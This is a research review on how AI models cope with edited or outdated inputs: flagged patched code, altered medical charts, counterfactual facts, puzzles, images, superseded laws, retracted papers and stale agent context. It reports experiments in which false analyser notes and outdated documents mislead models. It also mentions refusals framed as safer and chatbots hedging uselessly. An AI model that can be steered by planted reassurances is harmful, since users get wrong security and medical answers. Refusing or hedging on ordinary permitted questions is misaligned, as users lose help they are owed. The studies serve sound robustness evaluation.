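A detector can achieve high recall simply by flagging more code. *MultiVer* (Rajan, 2026) uses four agents to check Python code for security flaws, bugs, poor performance and bad style. In its main setting, it flags code if either the security agent or the bug-finding agent raises a concern. It found 82.7% of the vulnerabilities in a set of 100 vulnerable and 102 fixed samples, more than a version of GPT-3.5 trained for the task (81.3%).

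But MultiVer also flagged 85% of the fixed samples, so its gap is slightly below zero. Its precision was 48.8%, lower than the 49.5% it would have reached by flagging all 202 samples. Rajan attributes the false alarms to dangerous operations that remain in the code after the fix. For example, `get_url()` and `get_safe_url()` may differ by a single validation call, but both handle URLs, and the model flags both.

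Changing MultiVer's settings affected how much code it flagged, but didn't make it better at telling vulnerable samples from fixed ones. With a weighted vote, it flagged 37.7% of the vulnerable samples and 35.3% of the fixed ones. Without a component that looks up similar code, it flagged 92.0% and 94.1%.

Rajan defends the high recall because a missed vulnerability can lead to a breach, while a false alarm only wastes review time. That argument works only if flagged code is more likely to be vulnerable than unflagged code, and in this test it wasn't. MultiVer may still separate vulnerable functions from ordinary code, but neither of its two benchmarks can show this. The only safe examples in one are fixed versions of vulnerable functions, and the other has no safe examples.

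Reasoning can have a similar effect. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) tested a DeepSeek model on 187 PrimeVul pairs. Without extended reasoning, the model found 45% of the vulnerable versions and flagged about 27% of the patched ones. With reasoning, it found 78% but flagged 64% of the patched versions, so the gap between the two rates narrowed from about 18 points to 14. In SBVUL, by contrast, raising Opus 5.5's reasoning effort from medium to the higher setting widened the gap from 36.5 points to 39.5, at 3.5 times the cost. Pinzger and colleagues ran each setting only once and warn that differences of a few points may be chance.

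### What fine-tuned models learn

Developers often fine-tune a model for this task, which means training it further on labelled examples. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*, examined how the choice of safe examples affects what the model learns. They fine-tuned five open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on vulnerable functions, together with either unrelated harmless functions or patched versions of the vulnerable ones. For some models, the training data also included a written explanation of each answer.

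The models trained on unrelated functions without explanations flagged 94–95% of safe, patched functions as vulnerable. On new examples of the kind they were trained on, they flagged only 22–30% of the harmless functions and found 80–85% of the vulnerable ones.

The table shows results for all four kinds of training on vulnerable and patched functions. The ranges cover the five models.

| Safe examples in training | Explanations | Vulnerable flagged | Patched flagged | Gap (points) |
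|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated functions | No | 97–98% | 94–95% | 2–3 |
| Unrelated functions | Yes | 46–69% | 40–65% | 3–6 |
| Patched versions | No | 57–78% | 46–68% | 5–11 |
| Patched versions | Yes | 46–60% | 41–54% | 3–7 |

Huang and colleagues call the failure a "semantic trap," in which the model learns what vulnerable code tends to look like instead of what makes it vulnerable. For instance, a function that unpacks an image file is more likely to contain a memory error than one that prints a help message. A model can use this difference to tell vulnerable functions from unrelated ones, but not from their patched versions, which still do the same job.

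With explanations, the models flagged patched code as vulnerable much less often, but they also found far fewer vulnerabilities, so the gap between their flag rates on vulnerable and patched code hardly changed. Training on pairs widened that gap somewhat, but to no more than 11 points.

Poor labels may explain part of this weak result. Huang and colleagues combined PrimeVul with two older collections in which, according to Ding and colleagues, only 52% and 60% of the functions labeled vulnerable were labeled correctly. If a function was never vulnerable, a model can't learn anything about security from the difference between it and its "patched" version. But such labels don't explain why false alarms rose from 22–30% on unrelated functions to 94–95% on patched ones.

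### Are the false alarms really false?

Li and colleagues argue that benchmarks have made models look worse than they are because context is missing. In one of their examples, a patched function requests memory through a helper called `erealloc`. The standard C function for this can fail and return a null pointer. GPT-4o treated the helper as if it could do the same and flagged the patched code. But `erealloc` stops the program if it fails, so the problem cannot arise. Even a human expert could not have known this from the function alone.

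They also point out that a patch removes one flaw and that the function may contain others. This is a fair objection to PrimeVul, which labels the patched version as harmless without a separate search for other flaws. A correct alarm on a patched function can therefore count as an error.

To address both problems, Li and colleagues built a test called CORRECT. It gives the model the definitions of the functions and data types the code uses. It counts an alarm on patched code as false only if the model's explanation points to the flaw the patch fixed. Across 400 pairs, the best model, DeepSeek-R1, got 37% right, with a precision of nearly 80%. Without the added context and the new scoring rule, most models had a precision of 50–55%, which is close to guessing.

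However, the prompts also named the type of weakness to look for and marked the lines that might be relevant. An auditor who doesn't yet know whether there is a flaw couldn't provide those hints. The improvement therefore reflects the hints and more forgiving scoring as well as context, and the models still missed more than half of the vulnerabilities.

SBVUL is a better test of the argument about context because its agents could look up any definition in the project. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash made about 25 searches per function in the second phase and still flagged 60.5% of the patched functions. Opus 5.5 made almost three times as many searches at the higher reasoning effort as at medium (13.8 against 4.7), but flagged slightly more of the patched functions (54% against 52%). Missing context can cause false alarms, as the `erealloc` example shows, but these agents raised them even with access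 to the context. Pinzger and colleagues did not run SBVUL without repository access, so the results don't show how many errors the searches avoided.

The argument about other flaws holds up better. When Pinzger and colleagues applied the scoring rule from CORRECT, the share of pairs that Opus 5.5 got right rose from 42.0% to 75.5%. Their other scores under this rule imply that only 18 or 19 of the 108 patched functions the model flagged had an explanation that pointed to the repaired flaw, while the explanations for the other 90 or so pointed to something else.

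Rajan's account of surviving patterns may fit MultiVer, but it explains only a minority of the alarms raised by Opus 5.5, the strongest model. If Opus 5.5 were reacting mainly to the dangerous statement that the patch left in place, most of its explanations should describe the old flaw.

We don't yet know how many of those 90 alarms are correct. Pinzger and colleagues caution that the lenient rule excuses all of them without checking whether the reported flaw exists. The strict rule counts them all as errors. Some are probably correct, but it would be surprising if nearly half of these repaired functions contained another exploitable flaw. Security experts could examine a sample, but checking the projects' later history would be easier. About two thirds of the vulnerabilities date from 2021 or 2022, so developers have had years to find and fix any other flaws in the same functions.

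Which score matters also depends on the user. Someone who wants to know whether a particular flaw is gone can ignore unrelated alarms, so the lenient score is closer to what they need. A developer who reviews everything the tool flags has to spend time on every alarm.

### Noticing the check and judging it correctly

A model can notice a patch and still get the answer wrong. Li and colleagues examined 21 patched functions that DeepSeek-R1 wrongly flagged and DeepSeek-V3, a model without extended reasoning, cleared. DeepSeek-R1 overlooked the patch in only 2 of them. In the other 19, it discussed the patch but wrongly concluded that the fix was insufficient, including 6 where it had first reached the right answer. DeepSeek-V3 overlooked the patch in 6 of the 16 cases where only it was wrong.

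Correct verdicts can also rest on bad reasoning. In *Beyond True or False*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked ten models about 114 vulnerabilities and their patches, with the surrounding code included. They used GPT-5 to compare each explanation with a root cause that human experts had verified. The explanation was wrong in 30.3% of the correct verdicts. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly flagged a function but attributed the flaw to a harmless line and called the faulty one "good practice", so a developer who followed this advice would have left the flaw in place.

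The ten models were older ones, such as Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1, and the best of them reasoned correctly about both versions in fewer than 30% of pairs. In SBVUL, Opus 5.5 correctly explained the flaw in 73 of the 84 pairs it got right, although the two studies judged explanations differently.

Lu and colleagues then made changes that did not affect the programs' behaviour, such as renaming variables and adding code that never runs. On 100 small test programs, the models' combined F1 score for reasoning, which balances precision and recall, fell by an average of 26.7 points. These edits therefore affected the models' reasoning, yet the models often failed to respond correctly to the edit that made the code safe.

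Liu and Gao found that models can use the added check if something directs them to it. They gave models notes about the code in the style of a static analyser, a program that inspects code without running it. Some notes on patched functions falsely stated that the check was missing. A DeepSeek model raised fewer false alarms with these notes than with true notes about the same operations. Without extended reasoning, it correctly cleared 79% of the patched functions with the false notes and 67% with the true ones. With extended reasoning, it cleared 55% and 37%, respectively. The models typically went to the line in question, found the check and dismissed the note.

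Notes falsely claiming that a vulnerable function contained the missing check had the opposite effect. With these notes, the DeepSeek model without reasoning found 64% of the vulnerabilities instead of 75%, and detection fell by 19 percentage points in two of the other models. Liu and Gao suggest that a model searches for a check when told it is missing, but has a reason to stop looking when told it is there.

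The models can often catch a false reassurance. When Liu and Gao asked the same DeepSeek model to verify each claim in a separate step, it rejected 76% of the false ones. On 300 new pairs, the model found 54% of vulnerabilities despite false reassurance, and 66% when it was also shown the results of this step. A second model improved by only 6 points, which may be due to chance. Rewording the notes as claims to verify, without a separate step, at first produced a gain of 18 points, but on new functions the gain fell to 8 points and was no longer statistically significant.

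These results matter for any detector that also receives a function's commit history. A commit message such as "fix buffer overflow" also suggests that the code is safe, which can be wrong if the fix is incomplete. Liu and Gao tested analyser notes rather than commit messages, but if models treat the two alike, a detector could clear a function because its history mentions a fix, without checking that the fix works.

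## Edited documents, records and familiar questions

Changing a few words in a document can reverse the right answer to a question about it, just as adding a length check can in code. *Better Call CLAUSE* (2025), a test of how well models audit contracts, includes a clause that gives borrowers at least 90 days to catch up on a late payment before they default. In the altered version, the lender can declare default after 30 days. Both versions are ordinary legal English, so the altered one shows no sign of having been edited.

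A language model may also answer from memory, without using the changed words, if it memorized the original during training or saw thousands of similar documents.

### Cancer charts with one fact changed

Turk's Causal Sensitivity Score measures whether a model's advice on cancer treatment changes when the facts in the patient's chart do. It uses 224 cases from tumour boards, meetings where specialists agree on a patient's treatment. Before running any model, Turk defined 12 kinds of edit and a rule for scoring each. One edit changes a tumour from HER2-positive to HER2-negative, and the model should then drop the drugs that target the HER2 protein. Another deletes the record of an operation, and the model should then stop recommending treatment that follows surgery.

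Each model wrote recommendations for the original chart and, separately, for the edited one. A second model compared the two sets. It gave 1 point if the advice changed as the rule required, half a point if the response was partial (for example, if it acknowledged the new fact but kept the old advice), and 0 if nothing changed. The table shows average scores in percent.

| Edit | Edited charts | Grok 4.20 | GPT-5.4 mini | Opus 4.7 | GPT-5 | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
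|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed earlier treatment added | 269 | 86.8 | 79.4 | 77.0 | 77.9 | 76.6 | 58.2 |
| Biomarker result changed | 129 | 49.6 | 47.7 | 52.3 | 50.4 | 41.5 | 32.6 |
| Biomarker results deleted | 80 | 22.5 | 29.4 | 31.6 | 40.6 | 26.9 | 39.4 |
| Surgery status switched | 306 | 17.2 | 14.2 | 11.9 | 8.2 | 8.3 | 3.9 |
| All edits | 789 | 47.3 | 43.9 | 43.2 | 42.7 | 39.4 | 30.9 |

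The total includes five changes of cancer stage, too few to interpret. The models responded well to an added treatment failure (58% to 87%) but hardly at all to a switch in surgery status (4% to 17%).

An older score, which measures how much of the specialists' agreed plan a model's advice covers, would not have revealed this. GPT-5 ranked first of the six models on that score but fourth on Turk's, while Grok 4.20 ranked last on it but first on Turk's. With only six models, the reversal could be chance (p = 0.36). But the two scores can diverge, because a model that always proposes the standard regimen for a given cancer will agree with the specialists about most patients, whatever their charts contain.

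The models may also have lost track of the surgery because the charts are typically 80,000 characters long. Turk therefore repeated 100 of the surgery edits with a tool that let each model look up the chart one section at a time. Five of the six models improved. Sonnet 4.6 improved the most, from 7.0% to 27.3%, the best surgery score in the study. GPT-5.4 stayed at 5.0%, although it opened nearly the same sections as the others.

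Much of the improvement came from partial credit. Even with the tool, Sonnet 4.6 fully corrected its advice in only 14% of cases, and the other models did so in 0% to 8%. Adding the tool also changed the prompt and how the chart was divided, so Turk can't attribute the gains to lookup alone.

### Why the surgery scores are hard to interpret

Some of the edited charts made no sense because Turk edited them with a program that finds and replaces text. The program could delete an operation but leave a later note describing the patient as "post-op", or insert an operation intended as a cure for a patient whose cancer had already spread. Three medical professionals reviewed 49 answers to surgery edits, and at least one called the scenario incoherent in 29 of them.

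A careful doctor who read such a chart would suspect an error in the record and leave the treatment unchanged until someone had checked the record. A model that did the same would score zero on these cases, so the test penalises the caution that a system should show when handling altered inputs.

Turk replies that the result holds when only coherent cases are counted. This is true in the reviewed sample, where the average score is about 10% both for all 49 answers and for the 20 that nobody flagged. But those 20 answers come from six models, with one to five from each. The scoring of individual answers is also unreliable. The judging model gave Grok's five coherent answers an average of 10%, while the human reviewers gave them 40%.

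Removing the flagged cases doesn't solve the problem of leftover traces either. A chart can be medically plausible and still contain a "post-op" note that contradicts the edit, and Turk has not counted how many do. Under the rule for deleted operations, the model should also mention that the operation is "no longer documented", but a model that sees only the edited chart can't know the chart once contained one.

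The low surgery scores are therefore good evidence that the advice rarely changed, but weak evidence that it should have changed. The scores for added treatment failures are easier to trust because those edits state the new fact outright and the models used it. Turk plans to stop inserting curative operations into the charts of patients whose cancer has spread, and to give half credit to a model that points out the contradiction.

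### When a text contradicts the model's memory

The models in Turk's study are unlikely to have memorised these patients' charts, so their failures probably reflect treatment habits rather than recall of a document. Other experiments test recall directly, using a single sentence that contradicts a well-known fact.

In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 open models 47,299 prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question about the capital of Poland. Here the model should answer "London", because the test measures whether it uses the text. On average, the models gave the remembered capital 30% of the time. Larger models relied on memory more. Small ones sometimes followed the text only because they had no remembered answer to give. GPT-2 and the smaller Pythia models, for example, could not name the author of any book in the test unaided.

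The wording of the question mattered even more than size. Replacing a plain question with "Of course, the capital of Poland is" and letting the model finish the sentence could shift its reliance on memory by up to 95 percentage points. When Fouilhé and colleagues replaced the single false sentence with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens (words or parts of words) supporting the same claim, every model followed the text more often. This suggests that a document with one altered clause is riskier than one rewritten consistently throughout.

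Newer commercial models nearly always follow a single sentence that contradicts what they learned in training. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested this with 450 questions about facts such as who directed a film. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted the false statement in 99.1% of cases and GPT-5.5 in 98.4%. When the models answered from memory before seeing the statement, these rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%, which suggests that an earlier answer can anchor a later one.

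Famous facts were harder to override. Once Llama 4 Maverick had committed to an answer, it accepted the false statement for 84.6% of obscure subjects but only 53.8% of famous ones. A model may therefore be more likely to ignore an edit to a well-known text than the same edit to an obscure one.

These prompts are unusually easy because the changed fact is right next to a question about it. Real documents often require the model to infer something from the changed fact. *Task Matters* (2025) found that when the text conflicted with a model's memory, every model performed worse on all kinds of task except those that required no knowledge.

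### Altered puzzles

Puzzles are a good test of this because a model may know both the question and its solution. Fascendini and colleagues tested nine models on riddles and found that they did much worse when the trick was removed. They also gave the riddles to 100 people, who solved 50.5% of the originals and 80.5% of the altered versions, so the altered riddles are not hard in themselves. In 90.8% of the models' errors on the altered riddles, the model had invented a trick where a literal answer would do.

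Newer models don't consistently do better. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost the least accuracy in the test, but Claude Opus 4.6, another newer model, was among those that lost the most, along with Gemini 3.1 Pro's predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

None of the nine used extended reasoning, which might have helped them notice the change. But extended reasoning can also lead a model to dismiss the change. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes a version of Fibonacci's rabbit puzzle in which the first pair of rabbits is permanently infertile, so the population never grows. A model without extended reasoning got this right. A reasoning model rejected the literal reading as trivial, assumed the infertility was temporary, and gave the usual Fibonacci growth. This is a single example, so it doesn't show how common the error is.

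Failure rates on some puzzle collections also exaggerate the problem. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) asked people to make famous puzzles trivial with a minimal edit. The instructions told them to check that large models still gave the old solution, and to try another edit if the models didn't. A collection built this way shows that such errors exist, but its failure rate doesn't measure how often an arbitrary edit would cause one.

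*PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) changes numbers or conditions in 25 classic puzzles so that the same reasoning leads to a new answer. In the riddles, the edit instead removes the need for a trick, so a model can fail either by recalling the old answer or by assuming that anything phrased like a riddle has a trick. Changing only the numbers removes the second explanation. The paper also rewrites 43 open-ended variants with a limited choice of answers, to test whether this helps models that fail on the free-form version.

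### Familiar pictures with one detail changed

In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with pictures. They used an image generator to make pictures of familiar subjects, then copies with the number of one part changed, such as a rabbit with four ears or a car with six wheels. They checked all 554 pairs by hand and asked 16 models to choose the right count from four options.

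The models averaged 91.6% on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the edited ones. People, who saw each picture for only a few seconds, scored 98.9% and 97.5% by majority vote. Of the models' wrong answers on edited pictures, 77% were the usual number for that subject, whereas random miscounts would have been more spread out.

Removing a part misled the models more than adding one. They gave the usual number for 64–67% of pictures with a part missing and 22–36% of those with an extra part. An extra leg is visible in the picture, but a missing one leaves only a gap that the model can fill from memory.

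Models have probably improved at this since 2025, but it is hard to say by how much. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) tested five models on three-legged birds and five-legged mammals and found an average accuracy of 2.12%. In *CounterCount*, the 16 models scored 46.8% on edited pictures without answer options. But the pictures differ, and *CounterCount* includes many subjects that are easier than legs, such as houses and flags.

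Models that did well on ordinary pictures did not always do well on edited ones. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 scored highest on ordinary pictures (96.9%) but only 47.5% on edited ones, behind two smaller open models, Gemma 4 31B (64.6%) and Qwen3.8 27B (62.1%). Within most families of open models, larger versions did better.

Alzahrani and colleagues tried several ways to make the models look more carefully. Warning them that some images were edited raised accuracy by 4.3 points. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted had the same effect, which suggests that recognising the animal triggers the remembered number. Extended reasoning added 3.8 points in the four models they tried it on. These gains are small compared with the 48-point gap between models and people.

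The models had at least some of the evidence they needed. When they gave the usual number, their internal attention to the parts in question was lower, and artificially increasing it reduced the bias. The illusion tests described earlier suggest that models do have trouble seeing some edits, so both causes probably contribute.

### Replaced laws and guidelines

A document can also become misleading without anyone changing its text. A parliament amends a law or a medical society replaces a guideline, and copies of the old version stay online. In 2024, for example, the European Association of Urology (EAU) recommended considering the drug sacituzumab govitecan for some patients with urothelial cancer. According to *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026), the 2025 guideline dropped the drug after its US approval for that cancer was withdrawn.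 A model that reads only the 2024 text cannot detect that the advice has changed.

*Vietnamese Legal Ontology* (2026) examined 78,361 published answers to legal questions and found that 36% cite at least one law that is no longer in force. Most of these answers cite a law that was in force when they were written, so they were right at the time. A system that retrieves them today could repeat them as current law.

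*Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) measures how models handle amended German laws. Since January 2025, tenants in Germany have been able to object to an eviction notice by email; previously, the law required a signed letter. A model that learned the old rule will tell the tenant that the email is invalid.

Sometimes the old version of a law is the right one to apply. In one case, set in March 2017, a police officer orders a blood sample from a driver without asking an available judge. That was unlawful at the time, but an amendment in August 2017 would have allowed it. The table shows how often models reached the right conclusion on both types of question. For the last column, software first removed every version of the law not in force on the relevant date.

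| Applicable law and model | No sources | Web search | Filtered by date |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version, ChatGPT-5.1 | 40% | 47% | 83% |
| New version, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 24% | 63% | 83–87% |
| Old version, ChatGPT-5.2 | 50% | 47% | 73% |
| Old version, Claude Opus 4.5 | 35% | 64% | 79–81% |
| Old version, DeepSeek V3.2 | 37% | 40% | 44–50% |

Many of the questions have only two possible conclusions, so guessing would often succeed. Without sources, ChatGPT-5.1 got 40% of the conclusions right but never gave fully correct reasoning. Refusals lower some of the other scores. Without sources, Claude Opus 4.5 declined to answer 25 of the 113 questions about old versions, which is safer than confidently applying the wrong version.

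Web search did not reliably fix the problem because it tends to return the current law. Models using it scored 20 to 24 points higher on cases set after October 2014 than on earlier ones. Prior and colleagues conclude that a legal AI system should filter strictly by date, not merely prefer recent texts.

### Outdated evidence that overrides a correct answer

Retrieving an outdated document can make a model answer incorrectly even when it would have answered correctly without it. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 reversals in medicine, law, software and online platform rules. For each, they checked whether a model gave the current answer on its own, then asked again with one outdated document. GPT-5.5 no longer gave the correct answer to 74 of the 83 medical questions it had answered correctly without the document.

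Part of this effect comes from models following instructions. In one experiment, two smaller open models changed 30% and 37% of their correct answers when the old document appeared in the prompt. When the prompt also told them to follow the document, they changed 66% and 75%. Developers often write such instructions to stop a model from relying on outdated memory, but here the instruction made the models more likely to change correct answers.

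Ahmed and colleagues found that larger models could apply a stated expiry date but rarely inferred one from a document's age. They took 50 old recommendations and asked each question twice, dated once before and once after the recommendation expired. When the prompt included only the dates, models mostly gave similar answers both times. When it also stated when the recommendation stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched correctly in all 50 cases and Llama-3.1-70B in at least 47. Smaller models improved less.

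These tests cover only clear reversals, and *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) also leaves out minor updates to guidelines. Minor updates, such as a new dose or age limit, may be harder to notice.

### When the record of replacements has gaps

A record of which documents have replaced others would supply the missing expiry dates, but such records are rarely complete. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested the consequences with 48 internet standards that newer ones had replaced. They wrote answers citing the old standards and asked four models to check them. With a correct record, the models caught nearly every outdated citation, as a simple lookup would.

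The researchers then deleted half of the replacements from the record, so it listed 24 replaced standards as in force. The models could still see the titles, dates and summaries of both the old and the new standards. The table shows how many of the 24 outdated citations the models caught.

| Model | Texts only | Texts and incomplete record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
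| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

All four models did worse with the record than without it. They caught fewer errors even when the record contained only a true statement that it included no replacement. False reassurance had a similar effect in Liu and Gao's code experiments.

Warning the models that the record was incomplete, or labelling it as an unverified note, restored most of the lost catches for Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude, but not for Gemma. These changes also brought back false alarms about older standards that a newer one had amended but not replaced. When the models had only the texts, every amended standard they wrongly flagged had almost the same title as the newer one. Shah and colleagues suspect that the models treat similarity between two documents as evidence that one replaced the other, so the high scores in the first column may not carry over to documents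 whose successors have different names.

### Retracted papers

Journals retract papers when they discover serious errors or misconduct, but copies without a warning continue to circulate. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested three open models without internet access on the titles and abstracts of 161 widely discussed retracted papers. In 82% to 88% of cases, the models answered that the paper had not been retracted, even though all the retractions happened at least nine months before the models' training data ended.

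In many of these answers, the models explained that nothing in the title or abstract mentioned a retraction. They had apparently looked for a sign of retraction in the text instead of using what they might have learned about the paper. Three papers in Thelwall's comparison set did have "RETRACTED:" in their titles, and the models, given the full text, recognised them as retracted in eight of nine answers. The models falsely claimed a retraction in only about one in 900 answers.

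Many AI tools did no better in mid-2025 even though they could search the web. *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, 2026) tested nine free tools on five tasks for each of 15 retracted papers, from summarising the topic to explaining the retraction. ChatGPT 5 completed all five tasks correctly for 8 papers and ChatGPT 4 for 6, while the three tools marketed specifically for research did so for none. When giving an overview of the topic, each of the nine tools cited the retracted paper without a warning in 2 to 8 of the 15 cases.

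A low count of citations to retracted papers can be misleading, however. *AI misuse of retracted literature* asked three chatbots 93 questions based on retracted stem-cell papers. ChatGPT based 74 answers on retracted work, Grok 3 based 53 and DeepSeek only 1. ChatGPT was also the best at finding the paper behind the question, so DeepSeek may have rarely used retracted papers because it failed to find them.

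Chatbots can also become more cautious without becoming more useful. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* reports that Metze and colleagues asked chatbots in April and again in July to pick out retracted papers. In April, the chatbots classified each paper as retracted or not. In July, they also described papers as "worth double-checking" or "high-risk", which Metze considers useless in practice.

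Giving a tool retraction data had a clearer effect. When MIT Technology Review tested the research tool Consensus, the tool cited 18 retracted papers without noting the retractions. The company then added retraction data from publishers, web crawling and Retraction Watch's database. In a later test with the same papers, Consensus cited five.

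## Files, accounts and tools that change while an agent works

An agent can read a value that is correct at the time and act on it after someone has changed it. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026) gives an example from an online shop. An agent reads in a settings file that orders of 100 or more ship free. Someone then lowers the threshold to 50. When a user asks whether an order of 60 ships free, the agent wrongly answers no.

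An agent acts on stale information when a file, account or tool changes after the agent reads it but before the agent acts. A change before the first reading doesn't make the information stale. The old information stays in the agent's context (the text the model receives at each step), and nothing there marks it as out of date. Some systems refuse to save a change based on an old version, but this check doesn't help when an agent only answers a question, because the agent saves nothing.

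Such overlaps are probably common where several agents work on the same software. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) counted 33,596 pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase) from five coding agents, and 79.4% were open at the same time as another agent's. Two open pull requests may change different files, so this figure measures only how often a clash was possible.

### Booking a clinic session and approving a claim

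In October 2026, Kadu and colleagues reported two tests of the read-change-act sequence in simulated office software. In the first, an agent uses mail, a calendar and a booking portal to choose and book a clinic session. The portal shows the session's location, then changes it once the agent starts the booking. The agent gets no message about the change but can see the new location by returning to the original page.

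The researchers gave Claude Opus 5 the same 16 bookings with three versions of the confirmation page. The first had no extra information, the second had a reminder to verify the session and a link to its record, and the third had the same reminder and link plus the current location.

In the second test, the agent approves an insurance claim, and the policy's limit changes after the agent has read it. The right amount is

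$$\text{approved} = \min(\text{claimed} - \text{deductible},\ \text{current limit}).$$

Suppose a customer claims 900 with a deductible of 100, and the limit drops from 1,000 to 600. The agent should approve 600, but it would approve 800 if it used the old limit. In this case, the researchers compared only two versions of the approval page, one without policy information and one that showed the current policy again.

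| Task and model | Nothing extra | Reminder and link | Current value shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic, Claude Opus 5 | 0 of 16 | 2 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Insurance, Claude Opus 5 | 10 of 10 | – | 10 of 10 |
| Insurance, Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 of 10 | – | 9 of 10 |
| Insurance, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 10 | – | 5 of 10 |

Opus 5 never succeeded in the clinic task without help, but in the insurance task it reopened the policy in all 10 runs without a prompt from the page. The instructions may explain the difference, because the insurance task refers to the policy in force at the time of approval, which hints that the policy could change, while the clinic task contains no such hint. The tasks also differ in other ways, so this explanation remains untested. In the clinic task, a different confirmation page raised Opus 5 from 0 to 15 successes, about as large a difference as any between models in the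 insurance task.

The zero in the clinic task doesn't show disobedience either, because nobody had told the agent to check again. Many people wouldn't reopen a page they had read a minute earlier.

The statistical evidence is stronger for the clinic than for the insurance task. In 13 of the 16 bookings, Opus 5 succeeded with the current location but not with the reminder alone, and the reverse never happened. This result remains significant after correction for the risk of a chance finding among the paper's 12 tests (p = 0.003). Sonnet 5's gain was significant on its own (p = 0.008) but not after correction (p = 0.078), and Gemini's fell just short of significance even without correction. The researchers chose the set of 12 tests after they had the insurance results, so the correction is an added precaution, not the planned analysis.

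These tests are small, with one run per case and page. Kadu and colleagues also started the clinic test with Sonnet 5 but had completed only 21 of 51 runs at the cutoff, so the clinic result comes from Opus 5 alone. Neither test included the newer Opus 5.5 or Sonnet 5.5.

### Why a reminder is a weak remedy

Opus 5 followed the reminder's link in only 1 of the 16 clinic runs. The experiment by Liu and colleagues suggests that this failure to follow links is the main weakness of reminders, because a notice helps mostly when the agent goes back and reads the source.

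Agents had to answer 40 questions from a folder of files. Each folder contained at least one false sentence, and as soon as the agent had read it, the test software restored the true one. All three models answered every question correctly when the files were true from the start. The table shows how many questions they answered correctly after a change.

| What the agent received after the change | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
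|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 15 | 24 |
| An alert naming the changed file | 26 | 23 | 31 |
| A comparison of old and new text, compulsory before answering | 36 | 31 | 38 |
| The outdated text corrected or removed from its context | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Even with the alert, which stated explicitly that a file had changed, GLM 5.2 read a file again in only 18 of the 40 tasks. It got 17 of those 18 right, but only 6 of the other 22. The gap is large, but the agent chose when to read again, so the two groups of tasks may differ in other ways.

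The compulsory comparison worked better but nearly doubled the text Sonnet 5 had to process, from about 590,000 to 1,080,000 tokens. Correcting the context took only about 500,000 tokens. Concord, the system that does this, records each passage's source and watches for edits. It replaces the old passage if the edit is small, but removes it and makes the agent read the source again if the edit is large.

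Concord's perfect score comes from 40 simple tasks in which every edit passed through the one tool it monitors. It also doesn't correct any summary or plan the agent has already based on the old text. If the shop agent had written "charge this customer for shipping" in its plan, that line would remain after the correction. The restored sentences were true, so models may sometimes have known the answer already, and the first row could understate the problem.

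### When the change breaks the plan

In the clinic test, the portal accepts the outdated booking and nothing appears to go wrong. Other changes block the agent's plan, which gives it evidence that something has happened. *STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu and colleagues, May 2026) presents 227 tasks of this second kind.

In one task, an agent has to deliver insulin to a clinic. After the van has left, an emergency order shortens the clinic's opening hours. The agent has to cancel the delivery, assign another vehicle and plan a direct route to arrive before the new deadline. Other tasks involve an expired hotel booking, a rescheduled flight or a closed warehouse. In 30 of the 227 tasks, the change makes the task impossible to finish, and the agent succeeds if it recognises this and tells the user.

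The table shows the percentage of tasks that a selection of models completed, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Impossible | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.8 | 31.3 | 23.7 | 52.2 | 35.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.9 | 29.9 | 24.3 | 52.2 | 34.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.6 | 30.4 | 21.5 | 52.2 | 33.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 36.6 | 27.9 | 15.8 | 63.3 | 32.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 19.7 | 13.4 | 7.3 | 6.7 | 12.9 |

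The best model succeeded on only 35.39% of the tasks and failed to report nearly half of the impossible ones. An agent that declared every task impossible would score 13.2% overall, slightly more than GPT-5.4 mini.

The low scores could have come from hard tasks alone, so Hui and colleagues also tested four models on versions without the changes, with the success criteria adjusted. All four did better, which suggests the changes account for part of the difficulty. The models also ranked in a different order, so a ranking from an unchanging benchmark is a poor guide to which agent handles disruption best.

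The scores don't estimate how often agents fail in everyday use, because Hui and colleagues kept a task only if the change made the original plan fail, and many real changes don't. The models are all older than Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, so the scores probably understate what current agents can do. More attempts helped, but the best of the three models given eight attempts per task still solved fewer than half the tasks, even though one successful attempt was enough. A model with only 4 billion parameters that the team trained on such tasks scored 27.2%, which suggests that part of the problem is a lack of training on them.

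By comparing successful and failed runs, Hui and colleagues identified three patterns of failure:

- **Acting on the old state.** The agent keeps to its plan after the change. In one run, it tried a blocked route again and again without checking the state of the road network.
- **Misreading the cause.** The agent notices the failure but explains it wrongly. One agent took a regulatory restriction for a technical fault and tried to repair it.
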